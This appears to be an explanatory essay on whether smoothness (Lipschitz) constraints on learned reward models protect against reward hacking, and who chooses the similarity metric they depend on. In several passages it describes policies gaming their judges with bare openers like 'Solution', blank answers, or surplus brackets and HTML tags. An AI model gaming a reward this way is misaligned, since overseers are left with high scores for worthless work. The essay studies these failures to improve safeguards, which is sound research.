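# Who chooses the similarity metric that smoothness safeguards on learned rewards depend on

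## Reward models and the safeguards that rely on smoothness

A reward model is a function that scores an AI system's behaviour. Developers fit it to human judgements or demonstrations because they cannot write down a formula for what makes an answer helpful or a backflip good. People can still say which of two attempts is better, and a neural network can fit a function to thousands of these comparisons. Developers then train a second network, the policy, to produce behaviour that the function scores highly.

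A learned reward function is only an approximation, and a policy trained hard enough against it tends to end up where the approximation is bad. Several proposed safeguards therefore require the reward to be smooth, meaning that similar cases must get similar scores. This requirement is meaningless until someone decides which cases are similar. It may shrink the problem of specifying human values, or only move it into the choice of a similarity measure.

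### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the method its present form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without access to the tasks' own scores. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds on average. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip.

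For a chatbot, annotators compare answers instead of clips. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The annotator prefers an answer that suggests an apology and a new deadline over one that begins "Just say you were busy". The network trained on such pairs is usually a language model that has already been trained on general text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes how engineers replace the part that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a single number.

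Call whatever gets the score a state: a situation in an environment, a stretch of behaviour, or a prompt together with its answer. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two states, the standard assumption is that a person prefers a to b with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Chess ratings work the same way, using the difference between two players' points to calculate the odds of a game. If two states have equal rewards, the model predicts that each will be preferred half the time. With a gap of 1, it predicts that about 73 percent of judgements will favour the state with the higher reward, and with a gap of 2, about 88 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible under the formula. Adding ten to every reward changes none of the predictions, because they depend only on the gaps. Capping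 the gap between two states' rewards therefore limits how strong a preference the model can predict between them.

### Reward hacking

A policy hacks its reward when it scores highly without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, high scores and real quality go together. Further optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features such as length or a confident tone can dominate the score.

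Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2023, using a fixed reward model in place of human annotators. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its true score first rose, roughly with the square root of the distance, and then fell. Distance here means KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which developers often penalise to keep the policy near its starting point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows slowly with more data, as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain that a thousand comparisons can support would take about a trillion comparisons.

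Their theory treats the true quality of each answer as an independent random draw, so a verdict on one answer gives no information about the quality of any other. Smoothness assumes instead that neighbouring answers have similar quality. If they do, each comparison also constrains answers that no annotator has seen.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that learned to exploit its grader. The policy was a language model trained on questions with known answers, and a second language model graded each attempt against the reference answer. This judge was not a reward model fitted to comparisons, but it filled the same role in training. The run collapsed, and the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments). They consisted only of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

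A policy doesn't find every error of this kind. For each worthless string, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. The string with the highest product was the first to be exploited in all 12 of the main runs that ended in hacking, whereas ranking the strings by acceptance rate alone identified the right one in only 6. The researchers had to plant the strings in the policy's training data because the original policy produced them only 19 times in 174,760 responses. An error in the reward does harm only if the policy can produce responses that exploit it, so a safeguard needs to work only on responses the policy might produce.

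### Why smoothness looks like a remedy

A learned reward model assigns a score to every possible state. An exploitable error is often a narrow peak, where one odd string or pattern of pixels scores far above everything around it. A limit on how steeply the score can rise between nearby states would flatten that peak but preserve broad regions of high reward.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that smoothness in the true reward can expose errors in the learned one. If the true reward changes only gradually between neighbouring answers, then two nearly identical answers with very different learned scores prove that the learned reward is wrong about at least one of them. In one of their runs, the policy got undeservedly high scores from its judge by adding surplus brackets and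 invented HTML tags, which should not affect a score for mathematics.

The most direct measurements come from image generation. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, define sharpness as the drop in an image's score under the worst small change to its pixels. They fine-tuned an image generator against one reward model and tracked that reward's sharpness alongside scores from two other reward models, which served as proxies for human taste. Sharpness correlated with those scores at −0.80 and −0.67, so images tended to score worse on the other two models when the reward around them was sharper. Quantities that drift together over a training run will correlate whatever the cause, so these figures alone prove little. Stronger evidence is that the other scores improved when Kim and Sim trained on a flattened reward, which gives each image approximately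 the lowest score in its neighbourhood.

Some errors cover a wide range of inputs, though. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, one specialised judge accepted a blank space as a correct answer to 27 percent of a set of general questions but accepted a full stop on only 0.4 percent, which looks like a peak. Llama 3 70B, a general-purpose model, accepted the blank, the full stop, the comma and the colon at rates between 71 and 80 percent. That looks more like a plateau, and a limit on steepness does nothing to the middle of a plateau. Ackermann and colleagues concede that their own method could favour a reward that is flat and wrong, although they did not meet the problem in their experiments. Anyone who calls these errors peaks or plateaus has already assumed an answer to whether a blank space and a full stop are neighbours.

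### The Lipschitz constraint and its metric

A metric is a rule that answers such questions with numbers. It assigns a distance d(s, s′) to any two states. The distance is never negative, is the same in both directions, is zero from a state to itself, and is never longer than a detour through a third state. In what follows a metric may also put two different states at distance zero, for example two answers that differ only in layout. (Mathematicians would then say pseudometric.) The Lipschitz constraint, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, requires for every pair of states that

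|r(s) − r(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′),

where L is a constant that sets the steepest permitted slope. With L = 2, two answers at distance 0.1 may differ in reward by at most 0.2, and by the formula for preferences the model can then predict at most a 55 to 45 split between them. Two answers at distance zero must get the same reward. The guarantees that follow from the constraint all inherit this dependence on d.

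Engineers commonly enforce the limit on a neural network with a gradient penalty or spectral normalisation. A gradient penalty adds a term to the training objective that grows when the network's output changes steeply near sampled inputs. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, so that no layer can amplify a difference between two inputs. The penalty acts only near the sampled inputs, while normalisation enforces the limit everywhere, provided that the functions between the layers do not amplify differences either.

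Gradient penalties and spectral normalisation have both been applied to learned rewards in imitation learning, in which a system infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a gradient penalty and found that their method failed to learn unless they kept the reward smooth. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a reward built from networks with spectral normalisation on every linear layer.

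In their usual form, neither technique requires anyone to name a metric. Both use the ordinary straight-line distance between input vectors, so an engineer who chooses the input format also chooses the metric, even without thinking about similarity. For example, if a robot's state lists its height in metres and its joint angles in radians, a difference of one metre counts as much as a difference of one radian unless someone rescales the numbers.

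### Other things called smoothness or distance

Smoothness here refers to the reward over states, meaning how little a fixed reward model's score changes between similar states. Three other ideas share this vocabulary.

Flatness over parameters means that a network's performance holds up when its weights change slightly. Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and penalise the gradient of the policy's expected reward with respect to the policy's own weights. Their theory links this flatness to smoothness over answers, but the link needs a distance between answers, which they call difficult to define for language models. They suggest measuring it in the hidden space of the model being trained, between the internal vectors it uses to represent text. Kim and Sim combine small changes to the image with small changes to the generator's weights.

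Smoothness of a policy's actions matters mostly in robotics. In *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) applied a smoothness constraint to the controller of a 100-kilogram humanoid robot, so that small changes in what the robot senses produce only small changes in its motor commands. This stops the robot from vibrating, but it does not protect against a bad reward, because a controller can move the robot smoothly towards the wrong goal.

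A distance between two reward functions, such as a learned reward and a known true one, is a single number that compares the functions as a whole. It doesn't measure how either function changes between neighbouring states. If the distance is an average over typical states, a learned reward can be close to the true one and still have a tall peak in states the average hardly covers.

### The same formula applied to people

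Research on algorithmic fairness has worked with the Lipschitz constraint for longer than most research on reward models, and with more attention to the metric. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, published at a conference in 2012, set out what researchers now call individual fairness: a decision rule should treat similar individuals similarly. Their running example is a company that decides which credit card offer to show to each visitor to its website. The rule M gives each person x a set of probabilities M(x) over the possible offers, and for any two people x and y it must satisfy

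D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d measures how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision, and D measures how different their treatment is. With the simplest choice of D, two applicants at distance 0.1 can differ by at most ten percentage points in their chance of seeing any given offer. The constraint on rewards is the same, with states in place of people, a score in place of treatment, and L absorbed into the metric.

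Dwork and colleagues point out that a rule that treats everybody identically always satisfies the Lipschitz condition. A constant reward likewise satisfies every Lipschitz constraint but is useless, so smoothness can only constrain a reward that gets its content from somewhere else. They also treat the metric as a matter for public debate. Ideally it captures who is truly similar for the task, and failing that it is the best approximation that society can agree on. They expect a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it open to continual refinement. They count obtaining it among the most challenging aspects of their framework.

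### The relocation claim

The same difficulty becomes an objection when applied to rewards. According to the relocation claim, a smoothness safeguard moves the problem of specifying values into the choice of metric without reducing it. For example, the answers "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" to a medical question differ by one character. A metric that counts characters places them close together, so the constraint forces a safe answer and a dangerous one to receive nearly the same reward. A metric that keeps them apart has to reflect the fact that the dose matters, which is the sort of thing the reward model was meant to learn. Whether the claim holds in general depends on premises about how much a metric must contain.

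It also matters who chooses the similarity metric. By default, an engineer sets it by choosing the input format and its units. The metric can also come from a pretrained network. The method in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) shares reward information between answers whose internal representations in the reward model are close together. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than pulling all rewards towards their average, which helped little in small amounts and did harm in larger ones. But the metric then comes from the same network whose errors need smoothing. Annotators could instead say which answers they find alike, much as they now say which they prefer. Experts could do this within their own field, as when physicians judge which heart patients are comparable. A regulator could also impose a metric, and people affected by the system's decisions could demand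 a say in it.

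## What a Lipschitz limit guarantees and how the metric changes it

A limit on how steeply the learned reward can change makes every human judgement evidence about states that nobody judged. The metric determines which states those are and how strong the evidence is.

### From labelled states to unlabelled ones

Suppose people have settled the rewards of a few states. Annotators usually compare states instead of scoring them, so take the reward r(i) of a labelled state i as a value that training has already fitted to many comparisons. Now take a state x without a label. By the Lipschitz constraint, r(x) can differ from r(i) by at most L · d(i, x). Each labelled state therefore confines r(x) to a range around its own reward, which is narrow if that state is close to x and wide if it is far away. Since r(x) has to lie in all of these ranges at once, it is at least the highest of their lower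 ends and at most the lowest of their upper ends:

max over i of [r(i) − L · d(i, x)] ≤ r(x) ≤ min over i of [r(i) + L · d(i, x)].

The mathematicians Edward McShane and Hassler Whitney published the theorem behind these bounds in 1934. If the labels themselves respect the limit, the lower and upper bounds are each reward functions over all states that match every label and satisfy the constraint everywhere, so nobody can narrow the range without more information. The upper bound satisfies the constraint because of the triangle inequality. Moving from x to another state y changes the distance to any labelled state by at most d(x, y), so it changes each upper end, and therefore the lowest one, by at most L · d(x, y). *Non-parametric Binary regression in metric spaces with KL loss* (2020) treats this way of extending labels as a standard method for predicting values at new points.

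Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau (2026), in *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer*, use the bounds to forecast farrowing rates on commercial pig farms. They show that the gap between the two bounds is at most 2L times the distance from x to the nearest labelled state. This also limits reward hacking if the labels are correct and the true reward obeys the same constraint. The learned and true rewards of x then both lie between the bounds, so the learned reward can exceed the true reward by at most the gap. With L = 1, the excess is at most 0.2 for a state at distance 0.1 from a labelled one. But engineers can enforce the constraint only on the learned reward and have to assume that the true reward obeys it.

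Ackermann and colleagues use the same assumption to calculate how wrong a jagged reward must be. Suppose the true reward can change by at most 0.1 between two neighbouring answers, while the learned reward changes by more than 2. If this held for every pair of answers from the policy, their formula implies that the learned reward's average loss on human comparisons would exceed the true reward's by at least 0.25. Random guessing, for comparison, gives an average loss of 0.69.

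Developers still have to pick a value inside the range. The lower bound never overestimates the reward, but it also never exceeds the best label, so a policy trained on it gains nothing by looking for states better than the best labelled one. The upper bound grows with distance from the labels and would draw a policy towards the states that people know least about. That is useful for exploration but a poor property in a safeguard. Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2021) describe researchers using the upper bound for exploration in *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces*. The midpoint between the bounds also satisfies the constraint and never exceeds the best label.

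### Two metrics, opposite verdicts

Suppose a medicine is safe at 5 mg and dangerous at 50 mg, and a question about it has three possible answers. Answer A, "Take 5 mg with food", has reward 1. Answer B, "Have 50 mg at mealtimes", has reward 0. Answer x, "Take 50 mg with food", is unlabelled. Suppose also that L = 1 and that A and B are at distance 1 from each other. A metric that mostly tracks wording might put x at 0.1 from A and 1.05 from B. A metric that mostly tracks the dose might put x at 1.05 from A and 0.1 from B.

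| Metric | Range that A allows | Range that B allows | Resulting range for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.9 to 1.1 | −1.05 to 1.05 | 0.9 to 1.05 |
| Dose | −0.05 to 2.05 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.1 |

The labels, L and the distance between A and B are the same in both rows. Under the wording metric, every reward function that fits the labels and stays within the limit predicts that at least 71 percent of judgements will favour x over B, although x and B both recommend the dangerous dose. Under the dose metric, every such function predicts that at least 71 percent will favour A over x. More careful training can't correct the error under the wording metric, because every reward the limit permits for x is wrong. Labelling x itself with a reward of 0 would require L to be at least 10, because x is only 0.1 away from A, which has a reward of 1.

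### L and the units of distance are one choice

The constraint depends only on the product L · d, so doubling every distance and halving L permits the same reward functions. "L = 1" therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units of distance. Sanjuan and colleagues fix them by weighting each input coordinate and requiring the weights to add up to 1.

The Lipschitz constant times the distance between two states is the largest reward gap that the model may assign to them. If that product is 3, for example, the predicted preference for the higher-reward state can be at most about 95 percent.

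But changing the units of a single coordinate, such as a robot's height, alters which states count as neighbours. Adjusting L can't undo this, because it loosens or tightens the limit everywhere at once and can't move x from the neighbourhood of A to that of B.

Someone still has to find a workable L for a given metric. Gottesman and colleagues tried different values on a simulated swimmer in a river, with a small reward at the downstream end and a larger one upstream. The limit applied to the total reward the swimmer could expect from a position onwards. This total drops abruptly wherever reaching the goal takes one more stroke, so strictly no finite L is correct. An existing learning algorithm still did best with L at about 1, which matched the steepest slope in the expected total once they ignored the small jumps. The algorithm explored too much with much larger values and poorly with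 much smaller ones.

### How many labels the guarantee needs

Suppose k numbers between 0 and 1 describe each state, and the distance between two states is the largest difference in any one of these numbers (the maximum norm). Let L = 1, and suppose the developers want every estimate to be within 0.1 of the true reward. To guarantee this whatever the labels turn out to be, they need a labelled state within 0.1 of every possible state. Each label then covers a cube with sides of 0.2. Five cubes fit along each edge of the space, so 5^k labels can cover it, and fewer cubes would not fill its volume.

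For k = 2 that is 25 labels. For k = 5 it is 3,125, and for k = 20 it is about 9.5 × 10^13. At four seconds a judgement, roughly the pace of the contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues, one annotator would need about 12 million years to label the k = 20 case. Halving the tolerance or doubling L turns 5^k into 10^k. Straight-line distance requires even more labels, because a ball is smaller than the cube around it. Under a bound in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017), about 10^27 balls would suffice for k = 20.

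Real states usually fill only a small part of the space. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied a standard set of small photographs, each consisting of 3,072 numbers. Photographs of one kind of object varied in only about 10 or 20 dimensions, depending on the measure. A guarantee for natural photographs alone might therefore need closer to 5^20 labels than 5^3,072.

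But optimisation can move away from natural photographs. Salvatore and colleagues also started from random noise and adjusted it until a classifier was at least 90 percent confident that it showed, say, a cat. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 dimensions, by the same measure that gave 10 for photographs. An image generator trained to raise such a classifier's score could therefore produce images far from every labelled photograph. The number of labels developers need thus depends on how far training can move the policy's outputs from the labelled examples.

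The number of labels required also depends on the metric. If 18 of 20 coordinates don't affect the reward, a metric that ignores them cuts the requirement from 9.5 × 10^13 labels to 25. This is the best argument that a smoothness safeguard is useful, because a few correct statements about what doesn't matter can replace an impossible amount of labelling. But if one of the 18 does affect the reward, no number of labels will make the guarantee true.

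### Too much distance and too little

A metric can put two states too far apart or too close together, and the two mistakes have different effects. In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, a policy exploited its judge by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags to its answers. Suppose a metric puts an answer with these tags too far from the same answer without them, at distance 3. With L = 1, the learned reward can then be up to 3 higher for the tagged answer, enough to predict a 95 percent preference for it, so the hack still works even though the reward satisfies the constraint. The remedy is more labels, since a few judgements on tagged answers would narrow the range of rewards permitted around them.

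Too little distance between states is harder to repair. If a metric puts two states close together and people value them very differently, correct labels for both violate the constraint. The developers can then raise L, which weakens the limit everywhere, or keep L and let the fitted rewards depart from the labels. Sanjuan and colleagues formalise the second option with a method that minimises the average misfit to the labels plus a penalty on the steepest slope. This pulls the fitted values of conflicting neighbours towards each other, which makes sense if the conflict is noise in farm records but smooths away any real difference in value.

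### Values with thresholds

Some differences in value are abrupt, such as whether a patient has consented to an operation or whether a vase is intact. A camera image of a vase with a hairline crack may differ from an image of the undamaged vase in only a few pixels. Suppose the two images are 0.01 apart and people give the intact vase a reward of 1 and the cracked one 0. With L = 1, the closest fit is about 0.505 and 0.495, which predicts a preference of 50.25 percent for the intact vase. Fitting both labels exactly takes L = 100, but a label then barely constrains the reward of a state 0.1 away, which could be higher or lower by 10. With two coordinates, raising L from 1 to 100 increases the number of labels needed for the same tolerance from 25 to 250,000.

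Ackermann and colleagues raise a similar difficulty for mathematical reasoning. They concede that one could argue the true reward is nonzero only for a single correct answer in a specific format, and such a reward isn't continuous.

Gottesman and colleagues propose to tolerate jumps by measuring slope only between states at least a distance α apart. Call the steepest such slope Lα. This works for the swimmer, whose expected reward resembles a staircase with many small steps, but it doesn't help with the vase. If some intact and broken states lie exactly α apart, Lα is at least 1/α, and the resulting bounds allow a change of at least 1 at every distance. Rewards run only from 0 to 1, so in that case the bounds exclude nothing.

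A designer could instead build the threshold into the metric, for example by adding 1 to the distance between any intact vase and any broken one. Some metric of this kind exists for every reward. But to use it, the designer must already know that breakage matters and be able to detect it reliably.

For text, developers who rely on a pretrained network to measure similarity may find that it places a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. An embedding model turns a passage into a vector, and the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared sentences with their own negations. For "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", eight of nine models put the negation closer than the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and the ninth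 rated the two equally close. The models did better across all the pairs that people had rated as mostly or completely equivalent, placing the sentence closer to its counterpart than to its own negation in 77 percent of cases.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a safety check that compares embeddings to decide whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. The check missed all 56 changes that broke the meaning. One changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, yet the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9608, which is a straight-line distance of about 0.28 for vectors of length 1. One faithful rewrite scored only 0.869, a distance of about 0.51. A smooth reward on these embeddings can therefore differ more between two versions of the same instruction than between giving the drug and withholding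 it. Raising L until the reward can express a 95 percent preference for withholding the drug would also permit a preference of over 99 percent between that faithful rewrite and its original.

The check did worst on changed quantities and on "must" weakened to "should", not on negation. The evidence comes from a small set of examples by a single researcher, and part of it favours embeddings. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the reversal moved the vector further in 29 of 36 comparisons. So the vectors capture some of the difference between reversing an instruction and restating it. But the distance mainly reflects how many words changed, and people tend to reverse an instruction by changing one word and restate it by changing most of them.

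Reward models can be insensitive to important differences even without a smoothness constraint. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two models that score the individual steps of a mathematical argument. Rephrasing or padding a solution moved the score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases, as it should. But when they attached the solution to an unrelated question, one model's score typically fell by about 0.8, while the other's mostly stayed high. A smoothness penalty could not have corrected the second model, because its score already changed too little when the question changed.

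### Image classifiers that ignored too much

Image recognition researchers ran into this problem while trying to solve the opposite one, known since 2013, in which tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, could make a neural network misclassify it. The usual defence was a blunt form of smoothness: training the network to give the same answer for every image within a fixed distance of a training image. Distance was typically measured as the largest change to any pixel.

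Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for images within that distance that people would label differently. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. For each of 100 digits, an algorithm found the nearest example of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new label.

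On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the algorithm succeeded on 21 percent of digits when it could change each pixel by 0.3, and on 37 percent at 0.4. The alterations by hand succeeded on 88 percent at 0.4. One classifier came with a mathematical proof that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could push its accuracy below 87 percent. It kept its original answer on 96 of the algorithm's 100 images, but it agreed with the human labels on only 63 percent of them, and on 12 percent of the images altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the right answer stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 0.4, and people labeled many of the altered images differently from the originals.

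The defences also made agreement with people worse than no defence did. On the algorithm's successful images at 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people 51 percent of the time, and the five robust ones between 8 and 27 percent. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks to resist larger and larger changes, agreement with people fell as resistance rose. The experiment tested classifiers rather than reward models, and digits are a simple case. But because the networks did what their training required, the experiment isolates the effect of a metric that puts different things too close together.

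Tramèr and colleagues also proved that the remedy, an aligned distance, is as hard to construct as the classification task is to solve. A distance is aligned if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. Anyone who had such a distance could classify every image by finding its nearest labelled example.

Alignment in this sense is a demanding standard, and smoothness can work without it. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) shows that if classes are at least 2r apart, a function with slope at most 1/r near the data can separate them perfectly and tolerate any change up to r. A threshold in the labels is therefore harmless if no actual case lies near it. In MNIST, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, which gives an r of about 0.37. Yet Tramèr and colleagues changed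 the labels people gave to images with alterations of 0.3. The data set had no images in the space between the classes, but that space included images that people could read and would label differently. A policy optimized for high reward may well produce states in such a space.

Later researchers changed the distance, the labels or the test. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) found that doubling the permitted change per pixel in small colour photographs cut one standard method's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 81 to 65 percent. They therefore added a learned measure of visual similarity to pick out changes that people would overlook. This worked with features from a network already trained for robustness, but not with those from an ordinary network.

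Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained a network on MNIST to resist small pixel changes. This raised accuracy under such changes from 0 to 89 percent, but lowered accuracy on the hand-altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues from 80 to 58 percent. They then trained a network on both small pixel changes and 500 altered digits labeled by ten people. It scored 79 percent under small pixel changes and 71 percent on the hand-altered digits. In separate runs that added altered digits only after the other training, accuracy on the hand-altered digits was 67 percent or more with human labels and 28 percent or less with labels from an algorithm.

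In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied how much larger models and more data could improve accuracy under attack on small colour photographs. Their best network reached 74 percent, and they projected a plateau near 90 percent. In a small study, people's accuracy also levelled off at about 90 percent, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. The researchers concluded that the attacks needed redefining to produce only images that keep their label.

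Recent work also uses data to set the shape of the neighbourhood. The method in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) adds noise to an image mostly in the directions in which similar images differ. Its guarantee is meant to cover meaningful changes, such as a slightly larger or smaller lesion in an X-ray. Natural variation shows how much lesions differ in size, but a doctor has to decide how much larger a lesion can be before the diagnosis should change.

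## The argument that choosing a metric amounts to choosing values

Every smoothness safeguard depends on a decision, like the doctor's, about how large a difference must be to matter. Critics of individual fairness have turned this dependence into a general objection. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) object in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that the Lipschitz requirement in a way "outsources" the problem of defining fair decisions to finding the right similarity function. The relocation claim applies the same objection to learned rewards.

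### Four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Every reward satisfies the Lipschitz constraint under some metric.
2. So the fact that a reward is smooth under some metric or other excludes nothing.
3. What a smoothness safeguard does exclude depends on the metric.
4. Choosing a metric means judging which differences between states matter.

The conclusion is that whoever chooses the metric makes the value judgements that the safeguard seemed to make unnecessary.

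Premise 1 is easy to prove. For any reward r, we can define the distance between two states as the gap between their rewards, d(s, t) = |r(s) − r(t)|. This distance, the implied metric of r, meets every condition for a metric. With L = 1, the constraint requires only that the gap be no larger than itself. Even the judge that marked the bare opener "Solution" as a correct answer passes, because its implied metric puts the opener at distance zero from every answer it marks correct.

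A metric fixed in advance, without looking at the reward, can make the smoothness test just as empty as a metric derived from the reward being tested. The discrete metric, for example, puts every two different states at distance 1. Every reward with a range of at most 1 then passes, because its values at two states never differ by more than the distance between them.

Something close to the rigged metric turns up in practice. Ben-David and colleagues report that developers often use a model's output layer as a stand-in for the metric, which tends only to justify the learned rule after the fact. For a reward model the algebra is short. The final layer usually multiplies an internal vector h(s) by a fixed vector w and adds a constant, so

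|r(s) − r(t)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖h(s) − h(t)‖,

where the double bars stand for length. A developer who measures distance between the vectors h will find the reward model smooth, with L equal to the length of w, whatever errors it has learned.

Premise 2 follows from premise 1. Premise 3 follows almost as directly, because the constraint contains only the reward, the metric and L, and L only sets the scale. The discrete metric, at one extreme, excludes no reward whose range is at most 1. The trivial metric, at the other, puts all states at distance zero and permits only constant rewards.

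Premise 4 is the only one that isn't mathematical. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (2018) lists what a fairness metric has to specify: which attributes of a person are relevant to a decision, how much each one counts, and which ones the decision must ignore. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls the similarity of two people "an essentially contested construct" and criticizes academic papers on individual fairness for often playing this down. Both works are about people, so disagreement is to be expected. But hardly anyone would dispute that extra brackets don't affect the quality of a mathematical answer, and in some domains physical facts might settle similarity without any value judgement.

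### How much moves into the metric

Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion can be read in very different ways. On the strong reading, the metric determines the reward, so choosing one is choosing the other. On a moderate reading, the metric does not determine the reward but is just as hard to specify as the reward is. On the weak reading, the metric determines only which errors in the learned reward the safeguard can catch.

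The weak reading is not an objection to using smoothness. A developer who knows only that layout doesn't affect how good an answer is could catch hacks that exploit layout, without knowing what does make an answer good. The strong and moderate readings would both make the safeguard pointless.

### Rules that pass the test and reverse the order

In *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023), the philosopher Tim Räz proves versions of the first two premises for decisions about people. Suppose an employer's records are detailed enough to distinguish every applicant, for example because they include fingerprints or photographs. If the employer uses the discrete metric and scores applicants between 0 and 1, any scoring rule satisfies individual fairness. Räz adds that the problem can arise with other metrics too, depending on how much weight they put on the features that single people out. Prompts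 and answers are just as distinguishable, since two different strings are always different states, and only the metric can make them count as the same case.

Räz's other method keeps the metric fixed and changes the scores. If a scoring rule satisfies the constraint, it still does after any transformation that never moves two scores further apart. One such transformation is a reflection, which replaces each score x with 2c − x for some fixed c. It preserves the distances between scores but reverses their order. If c is the hiring threshold, applicants who scored above it now score below it. However, a reflection is easy to notice because it makes an accurate rule inaccurate.

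A folding map reverses only part of the scale, like a pleat in a strip of paper. Folding the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 leaves scores below 0.4 unchanged, replaces each score x inside the interval with 0.8 − x, and lowers every score above 0.6 by 0.4.

| Original score | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after the fold | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

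The fold leaves 0.4 where it is and moves 0.6 to 0.2, so the better of these two applicants now ranks below the worse one, and below someone who started at 0.3. No two applicants are further apart than before, because each piece of the map has a slope of 1 or −1 and the pieces join up.

An employer could use this against a particular group. Suppose half of group A's scores and a tenth of group B's are spread evenly over the interval, and equal shares of both groups score above 0.6. By Räz's formula, the fold lowers group A's average by 0.08 more than group B's. Giving everyone in the interval a score of 0.4 instead, and lowering the scores above it by 0.2, would produce half that gap but be harder to notice, because nobody overtakes anybody else. Räz points out that such flattening can happen innocently when someone sorts scores into bins. These manipulations work only if the two groups'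 scores are distributed differently, and a separate requirement on group averages would prevent some of them.

The reflection, which replaces a reward r with −r, matters most for learned rewards. Since |−r(s) − (−r(t))| = |r(s) − r(t)|, the two are equally smooth under every metric, so no Lipschitz constraint can exclude −r without also excluding r. A policy trained on −r would be optimized to produce the answers that people like least.

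Human comparisons quickly distinguish r from its reversal, −r. If r(a) is 1 higher than r(b), r predicts that 73 percent of judgements will favour a, while −r predicts 27 percent, so one judgement in favour of a shifts the odds towards r by a factor of about 2.7. A fold is harder to detect because rewards inside the folded interval differ by at most 0.2. At that gap, one judgement shifts the odds by a factor of only about 1.2, and annotators would need about 23 times as many comparisons to provide the same expected evidence as at a gap of 1.

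Smoothness constraints also don't specify whether to correct an error by raising scores or lowering them. Ben-David and colleagues criticise the original definition of individual fairness because it prohibits treating similar people differently without identifying who is worse off. In their example, a rule accepts one person and rejects everyone else in a group of similar people. The smallest change that makes the rule fair under this definition is to reject that person too, which leaves nobody better off. A learned reward can have a narrow peak where a worthless answer scores too high, or a narrow pit where annotators correctly gave a dangerous answer a low score among harmless neighbours. Both violate the constraint to the same degree, so smoothing raises the correct low score as well as lowering the mistaken high one.

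### One metric, many rewards

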